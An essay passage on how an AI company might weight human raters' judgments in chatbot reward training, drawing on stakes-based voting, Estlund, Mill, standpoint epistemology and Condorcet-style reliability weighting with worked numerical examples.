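They allow an exception for groups whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. The hundred raters partly fit this description, because the company asked them whether the reply was wrong, not which reply they wanted. Having more at stake doesn't make anyone's answer to that question more likely to be true. A patient has far more at stake than the pathologist in whether her tumour is malignant, and that entitles her to decide whether to have the operation, but nobody would give her reading of the slide more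 weight because of it.

The company uses a single label both to record whether the reply is wrong and to help determine what the chatbot will do. Having more at stake can justify extra weight only for the second purpose. If the company split the label into two questions, the ally's knowledge would count towards whether the reply demeans the user, and disabled users' stakes would count towards whether the chatbot should send it.

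### People who cannot testify

Suppose a couple tell a chatbot that their newborn daughter has Down's syndrome, and it replies that it is terribly sorry. The baby has a great deal at stake in how her parents come to see her, but she cannot give testimony, so a theory that gave weight only to testimony would give her no weight.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the proportionality principle rests on a more basic one, that everyone's interests should have effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves when they can. When they can't, their share of power should go to the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests.

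Knowledge therefore matters again when choosing a trustee. The parents love their daughter, but they may share the chatbot's view of her condition. Adults with Down's syndrome know more about the life she could have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves trust parents with their children's short-term interests but doubt that parents have special insight into their children's long-term political interests. The baby's stake determines how much weight her interests should get, but the company would still need evidence about who judges those interests well.

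Future people also pose a problem of scale. If a chatbot's habits shape how people talk about disability for a century, the people affected could vastly outnumber today's users. Exact proportionality would give nearly all the power to trustees for people who don't yet exist. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by treating proportionality as a general guideline, and they would let the whole electorate represent future generations. That seems sensible, but it gives no present group extra weight on behalf of future people.

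### The slaveholder's stake

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The slaveholders had a lot at stake in the decision, so if people with more at stake should get more votes, it seems that the slaveholders should have had many.

One response is to weight votes by what each person has at stake, and rely on the enslaved having more. This often works, but the result still depends on how many people are on each side. Suppose ten enslaved people each lose 50 units from slavery, while ninety free people each gain 6 from cheap goods. Slavery then wins by 540 votes to 500. A function f that gave more priority to the worst off could double the enslaved people's total to 1,000, but slavery would win again if there were 200 free people.

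Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer more firmly that a theory of justice has to determine what counts as a stake. On their liberal egalitarian view, everyone should be master of his or her own life, so such a theory could refuse to count income from owning people as an interest that earns power. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle that disagreement democratically, whereas building one theory into the voting weights settles it before the vote. Yet Angell and Huseby also assume, without argument, a "moral filter" that removes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Both pairs therefore rely on a prior moral judgment to exclude the slaveholder.

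The best reply is that the case for stakes weights already contains the moral judgment needed to reject a slaveholder's claim to votes. Angell and Huseby want people to have a say in proportion to their stakes because each person is entitled to be the author of her own life. A slaveholder who demands votes on these grounds claims an entitlement that he wants to keep denying to others. Refusing him relies on the same moral judgment that justified giving people votes in the first place, and doesn't require a complete theory of justice. White South Africans who wanted to keep the pass laws could be refused for the same reason. Supporters of equal votes need a similar safeguard, since a majority with one vote each could also enslave a minority.

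This reply excludes an interest in ruling over other people, but many disputes about chatbots are less clear. Some users enjoy jokes about disabled people. Their enjoyment could be a small but legitimate interest or an offensive one that should count for nothing, and the raters disagree about whether the jokes do harm. Whoever decides which interests to exclude would largely decide the vote. The pitying reply is an easier case. Some people want comfort and others want a chatbot to treat them as competent. Both interests are acceptable, so the company can compare how much each group stands to gain or lose.

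### What stakes weights would change

The company could give the ten more say without telling the ninety that they are wrong. The ninety may be right that the reply is kind, but people like them will rarely receive it. Giving the ten more say on these grounds avoids an argument over whose moral judgment is better, and people may find it easier to accept. Berndt Rasmussen describes an experiment in which participants, choosing between voting rules for a dispute over a city construction site, preferred rules that gave more votes to the residents with more at stake.

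Stakes weights also don't shrink when a group's judgments prove unreliable, since its members have as much to lose as before. But extra votes help people only if they use them in their own interest or for the common good. If Charlie voted for the restaurant to please her friends, her three votes would make the result five to nothing, and she would go hungry. Berndt Rasmussen found that in a large electorate, under certain conditions, weighting votes by stakes almost certainly selects the best option even if voters are on average only somewhat better than chance at recognizing it. Ten raters are too few for that result to hold. If they proved to be poor judges of what disabled users want, the company should keep the weight that those users' stakes justify and find better raters.

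The weights would also depend on the question instead of the rater's identity. A wheelchair user might get twenty votes on remarks about wheelchairs and one on how to format a recipe. A disabled rater who liked the pitying reply would get as many votes as one who hated it. The man who has just lost his leg might get more votes than most of the ten on how the chatbot should respond to a recent amputation, since few people have more at stake in getting comfort when they ask for it.

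Raters who set these numbers themselves would have a reason to exaggerate. Flanigan and colleagues suggest giving each voter a fixed budget of voting power to divide among many issues. Disabled raters could then put more of their voting power into questions about pity than into questions about recipes. But the guarantee that Flanigan and colleagues prove for this method weakens as people's total stakes become more unequal. Someone whom a chatbot might demean in a dozen ways has more at stake overall than someone it is unlikely to demean, and equal budgets would hide that difference.

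Even with accurate weights, the losing side may get almost nothing. If the company used the 200 votes and the 90 in reward training, the fitted scores would favour the plain reply by about 2.2 to one. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, the chatbot would send the pitying reply about once in 2,900 conversations, so wheelchair users who would have enjoyed its warmth would hardly ever see it.

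## The argument for counting every judgment equally

Someone has to decide who belongs in the favoured group and how much extra say each member gets, whether the ten disabled raters are favoured for their knowledge or for their stakes. Many of the ninety would dispute that decision but have to live with it. A company that counts every judgment equally doesn't have to make it. Defenders of equal counting can accept that some raters understand pity better than others and still deny that this entitles them to a bigger vote.

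### Knowing better and having the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, calls the step from "I know best" to "I should be in charge" the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But even a doctor who knows exactly which operation a patient needs is allowed to perform it mainly because the patient consents. Most people never consented to their government, so expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over them.

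Estlund proposes that a claim to authority must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, don't qualify, but many merely mistaken ones do. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Catholics could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt it. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test.

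One of the ninety might grant that the ten have heard far more pitying remarks than he has, but suspect that this has made them too quick to hear pity in ordinary kindness. He may be wrong, but he is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's view his doubt is enough to block a scheme that gives the ten extra votes on the grounds that they judge better.

The economist Bryan Caplan answered in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfying reason than "because there are more of us". The ninety would, after all, be imposing the pitying reply on wheelchair users. In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too and said his question can sometimes have a good answer.

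Estlund defends democracy on grounds of accuracy as well as fairness. If all that mattered were giving everyone the same chance to affect the result, the company could flip a coin instead of paying raters. People want a vote because they expect human judgment to do better than a coin. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because all reasonable people can see that such trials tend to get things right. This gives some reason to doubt equal counting, because anyone who defends it this way accepts that the labels carry information about which replies are wrong, and some labels may carry more than others.

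The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy along with every other plausible arrangement, since a reasonable person could doubt, for example, that majorities choose well. Estlund replies that unequal votes put some people under the rule of others in a way that equal votes don't, so the inequality needs its own justification. Without one that all reasonable people could accept, equality remains the default, though he doesn't treat it as an ideal. A Rhode Islander's vote has more power over the makeup of Congress than a New Yorker's, and Estlund isn't sure he would want to change that.

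### Mill's extra votes for the educated

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill proposed that nearly every adult should have a vote and that some should have two or more. The extra votes would go to employers, foremen, bankers, members of the professions and university graduates. Mill thought it was impossible to tell which of two individuals was wiser, but possible to make a rough comparison between large groups. He held that everyone who had to obey the law should have his opinion "counted at its worth, though not at more than its worth".

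Estlund grants that education helps people govern well. But he denies that educated people must therefore govern better than everyone else, because other traits may come with the education and cancel its benefits. For example, people who seek a degree might be more racist than average and stay that way after they graduate. A government could adjust the favoured group until it matched the population by race, class and sex, but a reasonable person could still suspect a bias that nobody had thought of or could measure. Literacy tests in the American South, which Congress banned in 1965, kept many poor Black people from voting. Literacy makes voters better informed, but excluding these people removed a perspective on one of the country's main injustices.

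Estlund considers whether that example supports giving extra votes to victims of injustice, and decides it does not. Victims may have a special insight, but people can reasonably worry that injustice has also damaged the victims' judgment in some way. He is less sure of this than of his case against Mill, and leaves the question open to reconsideration, because claims that one group is wiser overall have long served bigotry, and a claim that a group sees one thing more clearly does not share all of that history.

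Mill's scheme seems to help the strong, whereas extra weight for marginalized people would help the weak, but Mill also thought he was protecting people whom others would outvote. He expected manual labourers to make up the great majority of voters, and feared "class legislation", in which the largest class passes laws for its own benefit. The more important difference is in scope. A graduate's extra votes would have counted on everything from tariffs to war, while the ten would have extra weight only on remarks about disability, where they have a specific reason to know more. The schemes might also differ in how long they last. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill wanted plural voting to be permanent, whereas a group's extra weight should end when its marginalization does.

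Mill's scheme is fairer in one respect, because he wanted open examinations that would let even the poorest person in the country earn the extra votes by proving his ability. The non-disabled woman who has spent years in the disability rights movement could probably pass an examination on how disabled people experience pity, but she can't honestly tick the box marked "disabled". Mill thought people would rightly resent a privilege that rested on presumptions about groups and ignored direct proof of ability.

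Mill also insisted that the favoured group must never be able to outvote everybody else. In the hundred-rater case, that would limit each of the ten to eight votes. They would then have 80 votes against 90 and would need to persuade six of the others, instead of the 41 they need when every vote counts once. He thought the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

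### Deciding who is oppressed

A company can't give marginalized people extra weight until it has decided who they are. Bruenig argues in *The anti-oppression paradox* that if people learn what oppression is by listening to the oppressed, they first have to know whom to listen to. They can't ask the oppressed, since they haven't identified them yet. If they already have a theory that identifies the oppressed, Bruenig asks why they would need the testimony.

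In *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, Cormick (2022) finds the same dilemma in Bhikhu Parekh's 1982 criticism of Marx. If people can see the truth about capitalism only from the workers' point of view, they can learn that it is the best one only by adopting it, so their justification for it is circular. If they can see the truth from elsewhere, they don't need the workers' point of view.

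Cormick's solution is to treat a standpoint like a clock. People check a clock against times they know by other means, then rely on it when they have no other way to tell the time. They could likewise check which groups noticed known injustices in the past, and rely on those groups in new cases. Cormick takes an example from José Medina, who discusses Samuel Sommers's experiments with mock juries. Half of the juries were all white and half were racially mixed. The mixed juries raised concerns about racism more often, and their white jurors did so even more often than their Black jurors.

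The experiments are only a partial check, because someone can raise a concern and be wrong about it. They are also better evidence for mixed panels than for weighted votes, since the white jurors became more alert to racism even though every vote counted equally.

A theory can be good enough to identify the oppressed and still leave them something to teach, which Bruenig's dilemma assumes is impossible. Someone can find out who the plumbers are without knowing any plumbing. The company can use undisputed facts, such as the number of buildings disabled people can't enter, to learn that they are at a disadvantage, and still not know whether a reply demeans them. Similarly, even a supporter of South Africa's pass laws could not deny that Black people had no vote on them.

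Undisputed facts can establish that a group is at a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage is unjust. Burglars are few, unpopular and often in prison. Hardly anyone calls them an oppressed group, because hardly anyone thinks the law wrongs them by punishing burglary. Until 2003, some US states treated gay sex as a crime. People who thought gay sex was wrong could see gay men much as they saw burglars, as people whom the law punished for good reason. Anyone who classified gay men as oppressed had to reject that judgment, which was the point in dispute.

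Disability is an easier case. Few people think using a wheelchair is a wrong that deserves punishment, so most can agree that a building without a ramp puts wheelchair users at an undeserved disadvantage. The circularity objection is therefore a weak reason to deny the ten extra weight, but it is strong wherever people dispute whether a group is doing something wrong.

### Religious conservatives and gay people

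Pew Research Center's *How Much Discrimination Do Americans Say Groups Face in the U.S.?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,589 US adults. Republicans and Democrats, including independents who lean towards either party, gave very different answers. These are the shares who said that a group faces at least some discrimination:

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Christians | 57% | 31% |
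| Gay or lesbian people | 50% | 90% |
| White people | 55% | 21% |
| Black people | 54% | 94% |
| Jews | 69% | 77% |

A company staffed by Republicans might therefore give extra weight to different groups than one staffed by Democrats. Choosing only groups that most people in both parties recognize as marginalized wouldn't solve the problem, because opinion changes too quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Republicans who said that Black people face discrimination fell from 66% to 54%. Facts about laws, wages and buildings are a more stable basis for deciding which groups are marginalized.

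Researchers disagree about religious groups as well. Todd, Yi and colleagues (2020) treated American Christians as a privileged group and asked whether support for Christians being in power and unawareness of Christian privilege helped to explain opposition to the rights of sexual and gender minorities. An evangelical who said that Christians have no privilege would presumably count as unaware of it, so the denial could not be evidence against classifying Christians as privileged. Rekis argues in *Religious Identity and Epistemic Injustice* that religious people can themselves suffer epistemic injustice, both as members of a social group and as people with a particular worldview.

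Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells the chatbot that he is gay and that his church thinks this is wrong, and asks whether counselling could change him. The chatbot answers that such counselling doesn't work and could harm him, and that his church is bigoted. Gay raters approve of the answer because they remember needing to hear it. Religious conservatives object that a machine is turning a boy against his faith. Each group says that powerful institutions ignore people like them.

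In a similar dispute, the US Supreme Court sided 8–1 with a Christian counsellor against a Colorado law that banned talk therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the First Amendment protects against efforts to enforce "orthodoxy in thought or speech". Supporters of the law believed it protected vulnerable children, while the counsellor thought it silenced her. The ruling was about free speech and didn't settle whether the therapy works or whether gay relationships are wrong.

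Tripling the weight of both groups' judgments would reduce everyone else's influence without changing the balance between the two, and if the company tripled only one group's weight, it would be taking a side. Sally Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, argues that consciousness-raising can, under certain conditions, give a group a warranted claim on others, but that a society may be unable to meet all such claims at once. The company could therefore still lack an answer even if both groups had genuine standpoints.

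The company can make some progress by separating the questions. Gay people are well placed to say what it is like to hear that they should change, and religious conservatives to say whether a reply insults their faith. The chatbot could drop the remark about bigotry without telling the boy that counselling would help. Whether it would help is a question for research, which neither group's testimony can replace. On the remaining question, whether gay relationships are wrong, giving extra weight to marginalized groups would favour whichever group the company had already decided was oppressed.

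Both groups could accept equal counting without conceding anything to each other. Many people may prefer it to special treatment for their own group. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported a poll in which 66% of white evangelical Protestants disagreed with setting up a federal task force solely on anti-Christian bias. But equal counting favours the larger group. In a country where most people condemn gay relationships, it could produce a chatbot that tells the boy to try the counselling.

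### Sex workers who disagree

Even when everyone agrees that a group is marginalized, its members may want opposite things. Under the "Nordic model", buying sex is a crime but selling it is not. Rachel Fraser told Mounk, in *You Just Won't Understand!*, that she came to reject this model after reading *Revolting Prostitutes*, a book by two sex workers, Juno Mac and Molly Smith. They argue that the law scares off clients, so a woman who needs the money can't afford to turn down a man who seems dangerous. The remaining clients want to avoid the police by meeting in remote places, where she is less safe.

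Rachel Moran, who was in prostitution in Ireland from age 15 to 22, reached the opposite conclusion. She regards prostitution as abuse, and she campaigned for the law against buying sex that Ireland adopted in 2017. The achievement thesis gives no basis for choosing between her view and the one in *Revolting Prostitutes*, because Moran, Juno Mac and Molly Smith have all examined their experience critically, worked with others who share it and published an analysis.

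Suppose ten of the hundred raters have sold sex, and six of those ten oppose the Nordic model while four support it. If the other ninety split evenly, the model loses 51 to 49. Tripling the weight of the ten makes the vote 63 to 57, which raises the opponents' share only from 51% to 52.5%.

Extra weight would make it matter much more who the ten are. If the company recruited them through a sex workers' union, nine might oppose the model. If it recruited them through a charity that helps people leave prostitution, nine might support it. With equal votes, the union's members would produce a result of 54% to 46% against the model, and the charity's clients would produce the reverse. Triple weight would widen either split to 60% to 40%, increasing the gap from eight points to twenty, and the company's choice of recruiter would determine the winner.

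Fraser doubts that she could ever fully grasp what life is like for a vulnerable sex worker, but she didn't need to in order to follow Mac and Smith's argument. It relies on ordinary ideas about supply, demand and bargaining power, which anyone can follow once somebody with the relevant experience has pointed out how they apply. This suggests that marginalized people can supply reasons others would have missed, and everyone can then judge those reasons with an equal vote.

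### Who speaks for a group

People who join a panel are rarely typical of their group. Táíwò's worry about elite capture applies here, and panelists also select themselves. If the company advertises for disabled people who want to help remove ableism from chatbots, it will mostly hear from people who already think ableism is a serious problem. They may be unusually thoughtful about it, but their agreement would be weak evidence of what other disabled people think.

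Companies may also prefer raters who give the answers they expect. Tilton and Toole warn progressives against dismissing marginalized people who challenge progressive views. These dissenters may be wrong, but ruling them out creates a feedback loop that protects the accepted view from criticism. If the company kept only those disabled raters who object to pity, they would all agree because the company had selected them for that view.

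Members of the same demographic group can disagree widely. In Pew's survey, 85% of Democratic women said that women face at least some discrimination, compared with 74% of Democratic men, 57% of Republican women and 38% of Republican men. Women were more likely than men to say so in both parties, which fits the idea that experience matters, but Democratic men were much more likely to say so than Republican women. A company that tripled the weight of women's judgments on its panel could therefore get very different results depending on which women it had recruited.

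If the company used finer categories, even six yes-or-no traits, such as being a woman, disabled, Black, gay, poor or an immigrant, would make 64 combinations, with fewer than two raters for each. The form also records only the traits somebody thought to ask about. Fraser says the left often overlooks the experience of poor people in rural areas. She also says feminists have mostly given up looking for an experience that all women share, and have concluded that solidarity never depended on one.

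The company also could not add up a person's disadvantages and multiply her vote accordingly. Patricia Hill Collins rejected the idea that the most oppressed group has the clearest view. In a passage that Fraser read to Mounk, Collins says that each group has partial knowledge, and that the most trustworthy ideas are those that many groups have confirmed from their different standpoints. On this view, agreement between disabled raters and, say, immigrants who have also endured pity would be worth more than extra votes for either group.

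### Self-interest and overstatement

Mill's fear of class legislation applies to any group that gains power over questions in which it has an interest. Suppose the company asks whether a chatbot that screens job applications should favour disabled candidates. A disabled rater may honestly believe justice requires it and also hope to get a job that way. Her label doesn't show which of these influenced her, and she may not know herself. The ninety have interests too, since some of them will compete for the same jobs. Self-interest is therefore a reason against extra weight only if it distorts the favoured group's answers at least as much as everyone else's.

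Giving some raters extra weight makes their exaggeration more effective. With the scores that Phutane and colleagues found, the hundred raters' average was 6.29. If all ten disabled raters gave the maximum score of 10 instead of their honest 7.15, the average would rise to 6.57, a gain of 0.28. If each of them counted three times, honest answers would give an average of 6.43 and exaggerated ones 7.14, a gain of 0.71. That gain is two and a half times as large, and it brings the average almost exactly to the ten raters' honest score.

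One rater acting alone would gain little, because even with triple weight she would move the average by only 0.07. Most raters also don't know how a company will use their scores. An organized campaign becomes more likely once a company announces that some people's ratings count three times. People might also tick "disabled" when they aren't, and more groups would have a reason to present themselves as oppressed.

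The company could use the median score instead of the average. A rater whose score is already above the median can't move it by going higher, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But the median would also ignore how strongly the ten object when they are telling the truth.

### Equal counting with an unequal panel

The argument for equal counting assumes a representative panel, and panels often aren't representative. Pew itself counts some respondents more than others so that its results match the adult population by sex, race, education, party and other traits. If disabled people are a sixth of the population but only ten of the hundred raters, each of them would have to count 1.8 times as much as each other rater to give the group its proper share. Rejecting this adjustment in the name of equality would treat the raters equally but leave disabled people underrepresented in the result.

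A representative sample can also be too small to show what a group thinks. Pew could not report how Jews, Muslims, or gay, lesbian or transgender people saw discrimination against their own groups, because too few took part. Pollsters often interview more members of a small group than its share of the population, then reduce their weight in the overall total. The company could do the same and learn much more about what disabled people think without giving them more than a proportional share of the result. Estlund similarly distinguishes political input, which can increase for everyone at once, from influence, where one person's larger share leaves less for others.

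Correcting the sample doesn't help if power has already shaped what people believe. Estlund takes up an argument from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who held that tolerant debate leads towards the truth only under certain conditions. When power gives some views more support than they merit, people on the other side may use disruptive methods that would otherwise be uncivil to restore the balance. Estlund adds the limit that "a spark may not be fought with a flamethrower". He is writing about political speech, but one could similarly defend extra weight for the ten as a remedy for a society in which few people have heard disabled people's views on pity. The extra weight should then be only large enough to cancel the distortion. To set it, the company would have to estimate how the ninety would have answered if they had heard those views, and people would dispute the estimate.

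### Witnesses and jurors

Estlund's argument is about who may rule, so the company might reply that it is only collecting evidence. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) says that people forming their own opinions about justice may rely on whatever sources they think best, even if others reject those sources. Courts similarly separate voting from weighing evidence. Each juror has one vote, but jurors may believe one witness over five others, and nobody thinks this violates the five witnesses' right to equality.

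Whether raters are more like witnesses or jurors depends on what happens to their labels. If people at the company read the ten raters' objections, compare them with other evidence and decide what the chatbot should do, the raters are witnesses, and the company may trust some of them more than others. If the labels go straight into a reward model without further review, the raters have in effect decided the matter together, and the case for equal votes is stronger.

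The argument for counting every judgment equally is still weaker here than in an election. Citizens can claim an equal vote because they have to obey the laws that result. Most of the raters will never receive the reply they are judging, and they are on the panel only because the company hired them. If anyone has a right to an equal say, it is the people who have to live with the chatbot's behaviour. They could put Estlund's question to the company, and the company couldn't answer it by saying that it had counted its hundred employees' labels equally.

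## How much extra weight better knowledge would justify

If the company treats the hundred raters as witnesses, it has to decide how much each answer should change its mind. Suppose the ten disabled raters (the members) are better judges of pity than the other ninety (the outsiders), for the reasons standpoint theorists give. The members then deserve more weight per person, but usually not enough to overturn a large majority, unless the people in that majority tend to make the same mistakes.

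A rater's reliability, p, is the chance that her answer is right. This assumes that the question has a right answer that the vote doesn't create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this assumption doesn't require moral realism, because standards that a society constructed before the vote could also supply a right answer.

### From reliability to weight

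In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance instead falls toward zero.

Condorcet's jury theorem covers people who are equally reliable. Bayes' rule shows how to combine answers from people who aren't. Suppose the company starts with even odds that the reply is wrong. A rater with reliability p says yes with probability p if the reply is wrong, and with probability 1 − p if it isn't. Her yes therefore multiplies the odds that the reply is wrong by p/(1 − p), and her no divides them by the same amount. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the company can multiply all hundred factors together. Taking logarithms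 turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds that the reply is wrong = (total weight of the yeses) − (total weight of the noes)

weight of a rater = log(p / (1 − p))

The company is most likely to be right if it sides with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a committee with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best two decide gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 92.7% for the weighted vote. The weighted vote follows the best two when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. Because the less reliable members still improve the result,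 a case for giving some people extra weight doesn't justify ignoring everyone else.

A person's weight depends only on her own reliability, but the ratio between two people's weights can be surprising:

| Outsiders' reliability | Members' reliability | Weight of one member, in outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 10.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.6 |

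An advantage of nine percentage points justifies ten times the weight when the outsiders are barely better than chance, but an advantage of ten points justifies only 1.6 times the weight when the outsiders are already good judges. Showing that members know more therefore isn't enough to determine how much more they should count, because the company also has to know how good the outsiders are.

### The hundred raters

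Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders are right 60% of the time and members 80%. With natural logarithms, each outsider has a weight of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and each member a weight of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. A member therefore counts about 3.4 times as much as an outsider, slightly more than the triple weight in earlier examples.

If all ten members say the reply is wrong and all ninety outsiders say it isn't, the totals are

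Members: 10 × 1.386 ≈ 13.9

Outsiders: 90 × 0.405 ≈ 36.5

The members lose by a wide margin. To win, each member would need more than nine times an outsider's weight. That would require a reliability of about 0.975, or roughly one mistake in 39 judgments, which few people could claim on a disputed moral question.

The company might favor the members because it thinks dismissing a justified complaint is worse than accepting a mistaken one. If it considers the first error k times as bad as the second, it should add log k to the members' total. But k would have to be nearly seven billion to close this gap.

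The result changes if the outsiders disagree among themselves. Suppose 55 of them call the reply acceptable and 35 call it wrong. After opposing votes cancel, the outsiders' net weight for "acceptable" is 20 × 0.405 ≈ 8.1, against the members' 13.9 for "wrong." "Wrong" therefore wins the weighted vote, though it would lose a simple count 55 to 45. The ten members could overcome an outsider majority of up to 62 to 28. Reliability weights help a marginalized group most when a fair number of outsiders already agree with it.

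These weights also matter more on small panels. If three people label each reply, one member outweighs two outsiders by 1.39 to 0.81. Any panel with a member would call the reply wrong, while the 73% of random panels without one would call it acceptable. A company using these weights would then label the same kind of reply in opposite ways, depending on who was on the panel.

### Mistakes that people share

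The members' heavy defeat depends on the assumption that the ninety outsiders make their mistakes independently. If they did, and each was right 60% of the time, about 54 would usually be right and 36 wrong. The chance that all ninety would be right is about one in 10²⁰. If all ninety agreed, that would therefore be strong evidence that the outsiders are much more reliable than 60%, or that something makes them answer alike.

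Raters who are kept apart can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and ways of thinking. Most of the ninety probably grew up with the idea that praising a disabled person's courage is kind. If that idea is mistaken, it will mislead many of them. All hundred raters also read the same instructions, which could mislead members and outsiders alike.

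In the extreme case everyone relies on a single signal. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* notes that the group is then right exactly as often as the signal is, however many people vote. Most groups lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence. A common approximation replaces n judges with a smaller number of independent ones:

equivalent number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

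Here r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler, who derived it in 1985 for numerical estimates. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

If r is 0.2 in both groups, the ninety outsiders count as about 4.8 independent judges and the ten members as about 3.6:

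Outsiders: 4.8 × 0.405 ≈ 1.9

Members: 3.6 × 1.386 ≈ 5.0

The ten now win, with odds of about 20 to 1 that the reply is wrong. Under full independence, the odds were nearly seven billion to one that it was right. Shared error reduces the larger group's weight more, because each additional person adds less than the one before. With r at 0.2, no number of outsiders could count as more than five independent judges, so even nine million of them wouldn't change the result. The ten win whenever the correlation in both groups is above about 0.025.

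The odds of 20 to 1 shouldn't be taken too literally. Suppose instead that there is a one in five chance that everyone in a group copies a single answer, and that the members otherwise judge independently. The correlation is still 0.2, but a unanimous ninety would almost certainly be copying, so they would count as one judge. The odds would still favour the ten, but only by about 4 to 1. The company therefore couldn't work out how confident to be from the correlation alone.

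Correlations among real experts can be much higher than 0.2. Broomell and Budescu cite an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages, and values between 0.76 and 0.79 in medicine. Experts may agree partly because they are right, so their errors could be less correlated than their judgments. If the errors at *Time* had a correlation of 0.60, the thirteen forecasters would have counted as about 1.6 independent ones.

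### Outsiders who are usually wrong

Besides correlating the outsiders' mistakes, prejudice could make them wrong more often than right on certain questions, even if they are decent judges overall. Suppose common ideas about kindness are sound on two-thirds of questions about disability, and outsiders are right 80% of the time on those. On the other third, the ideas are misleading and outsiders are right only 20% of the time. Their average reliability is 60%, but a majority of ninety outsiders would be right on nearly all the questions where the ideas are sound and almost none of the others. Adding more outsiders wouldn't raise the majority's success rate above two-thirds.

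Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found this effect when they asked art professionals to guess the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it cost more than $30,000, but their majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption once for each of them.

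If the company knew that outsiders were right only 40% of the time about pity, the formula would give each of them a weight of −0.41. Their ninety "no" answers would then add 36.5 to the case that the reply was wrong. Taken literally, this is absurd, because if the ninety listened to the ten and changed their answers to "yes", the company would have to treat the change as evidence that the reply was fine.

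Using one number for both kinds of error is a mistake, because someone who has absorbed a prejudice about pity will probably miss many demeaning replies but rarely object to harmless ones. Suppose outsiders approve of 95% of acceptable replies and 85% of demeaning ones. An outsider's approval multiplies the odds that the reply is acceptable by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12, a weight of 0.11. An outsider's objection multiplies the odds that it is demeaning by 0.15/0.05 = 3, a weight of 1.10. Ninety approvals would total 10.0, less than the members' 13.9, so the ten would outweigh the ninety even if everyone's mistakes were independent.

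In this case an outsider's objection should count almost ten times as much as an outsider's approval, so the company would discard a lot of information by weighting labels only by who gave them. The same reasoning can also reduce the weight of members' objections. If long experience of pity leads members to object to 95% of demeaning replies but also to 40% of harmless ones, each objection has a weight of only log(0.95/0.40) ≈ 0.87, and the ten would lose by 8.7 to 10.0. Their approvals, however, would each have a weight of about 2.5, because they so rarely approve of a demeaning reply.

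### Members who share mistakes

The ten may also be more alike than the ninety. If the company found them through one campaign group, they may have read the same books and learned to object to the same phrases. With members right 80% of the time and outsiders 60%, the results for unanimous groups would be:

| Correlation among outsiders | Correlation among members | Outsiders' total | Members' total |
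|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The members lose in the last two rows even though each is still the better judge. Anyone who uses shared error to discount a majority therefore has to apply the same test to the minority. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, estimating how reliable each bloc is as a whole, then weighting the blocs. If the company recruited its members from several places, it could treat each place as a separate bloc.

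The achievement thesis, that people develop a standpoint by thinking together, makes this harder. Suppose a series of meetings raises the members' reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 but also raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.4. The total weight of ten unanimous members then falls from about 4.5 to 3.0. The meetings may still be worthwhile, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discussion usually improves people's judgments even as it makes them less independent. But the company would do better to ask the group for its reasons than to count its ten labels as ten independent judgments.

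### Measuring reliability without an answer key

To set any of these weights, the company has to know how reliable its raters are. The simplest way to find out would be to test them on questions with known answers. But a rater who gets eight out of ten right could easily have a true reliability between about 0.49 and 0.94, so her weight could be anything from zero to 2.8. A rater who gets all ten right would have an infinite weight if the company treated her score as her true reliability.

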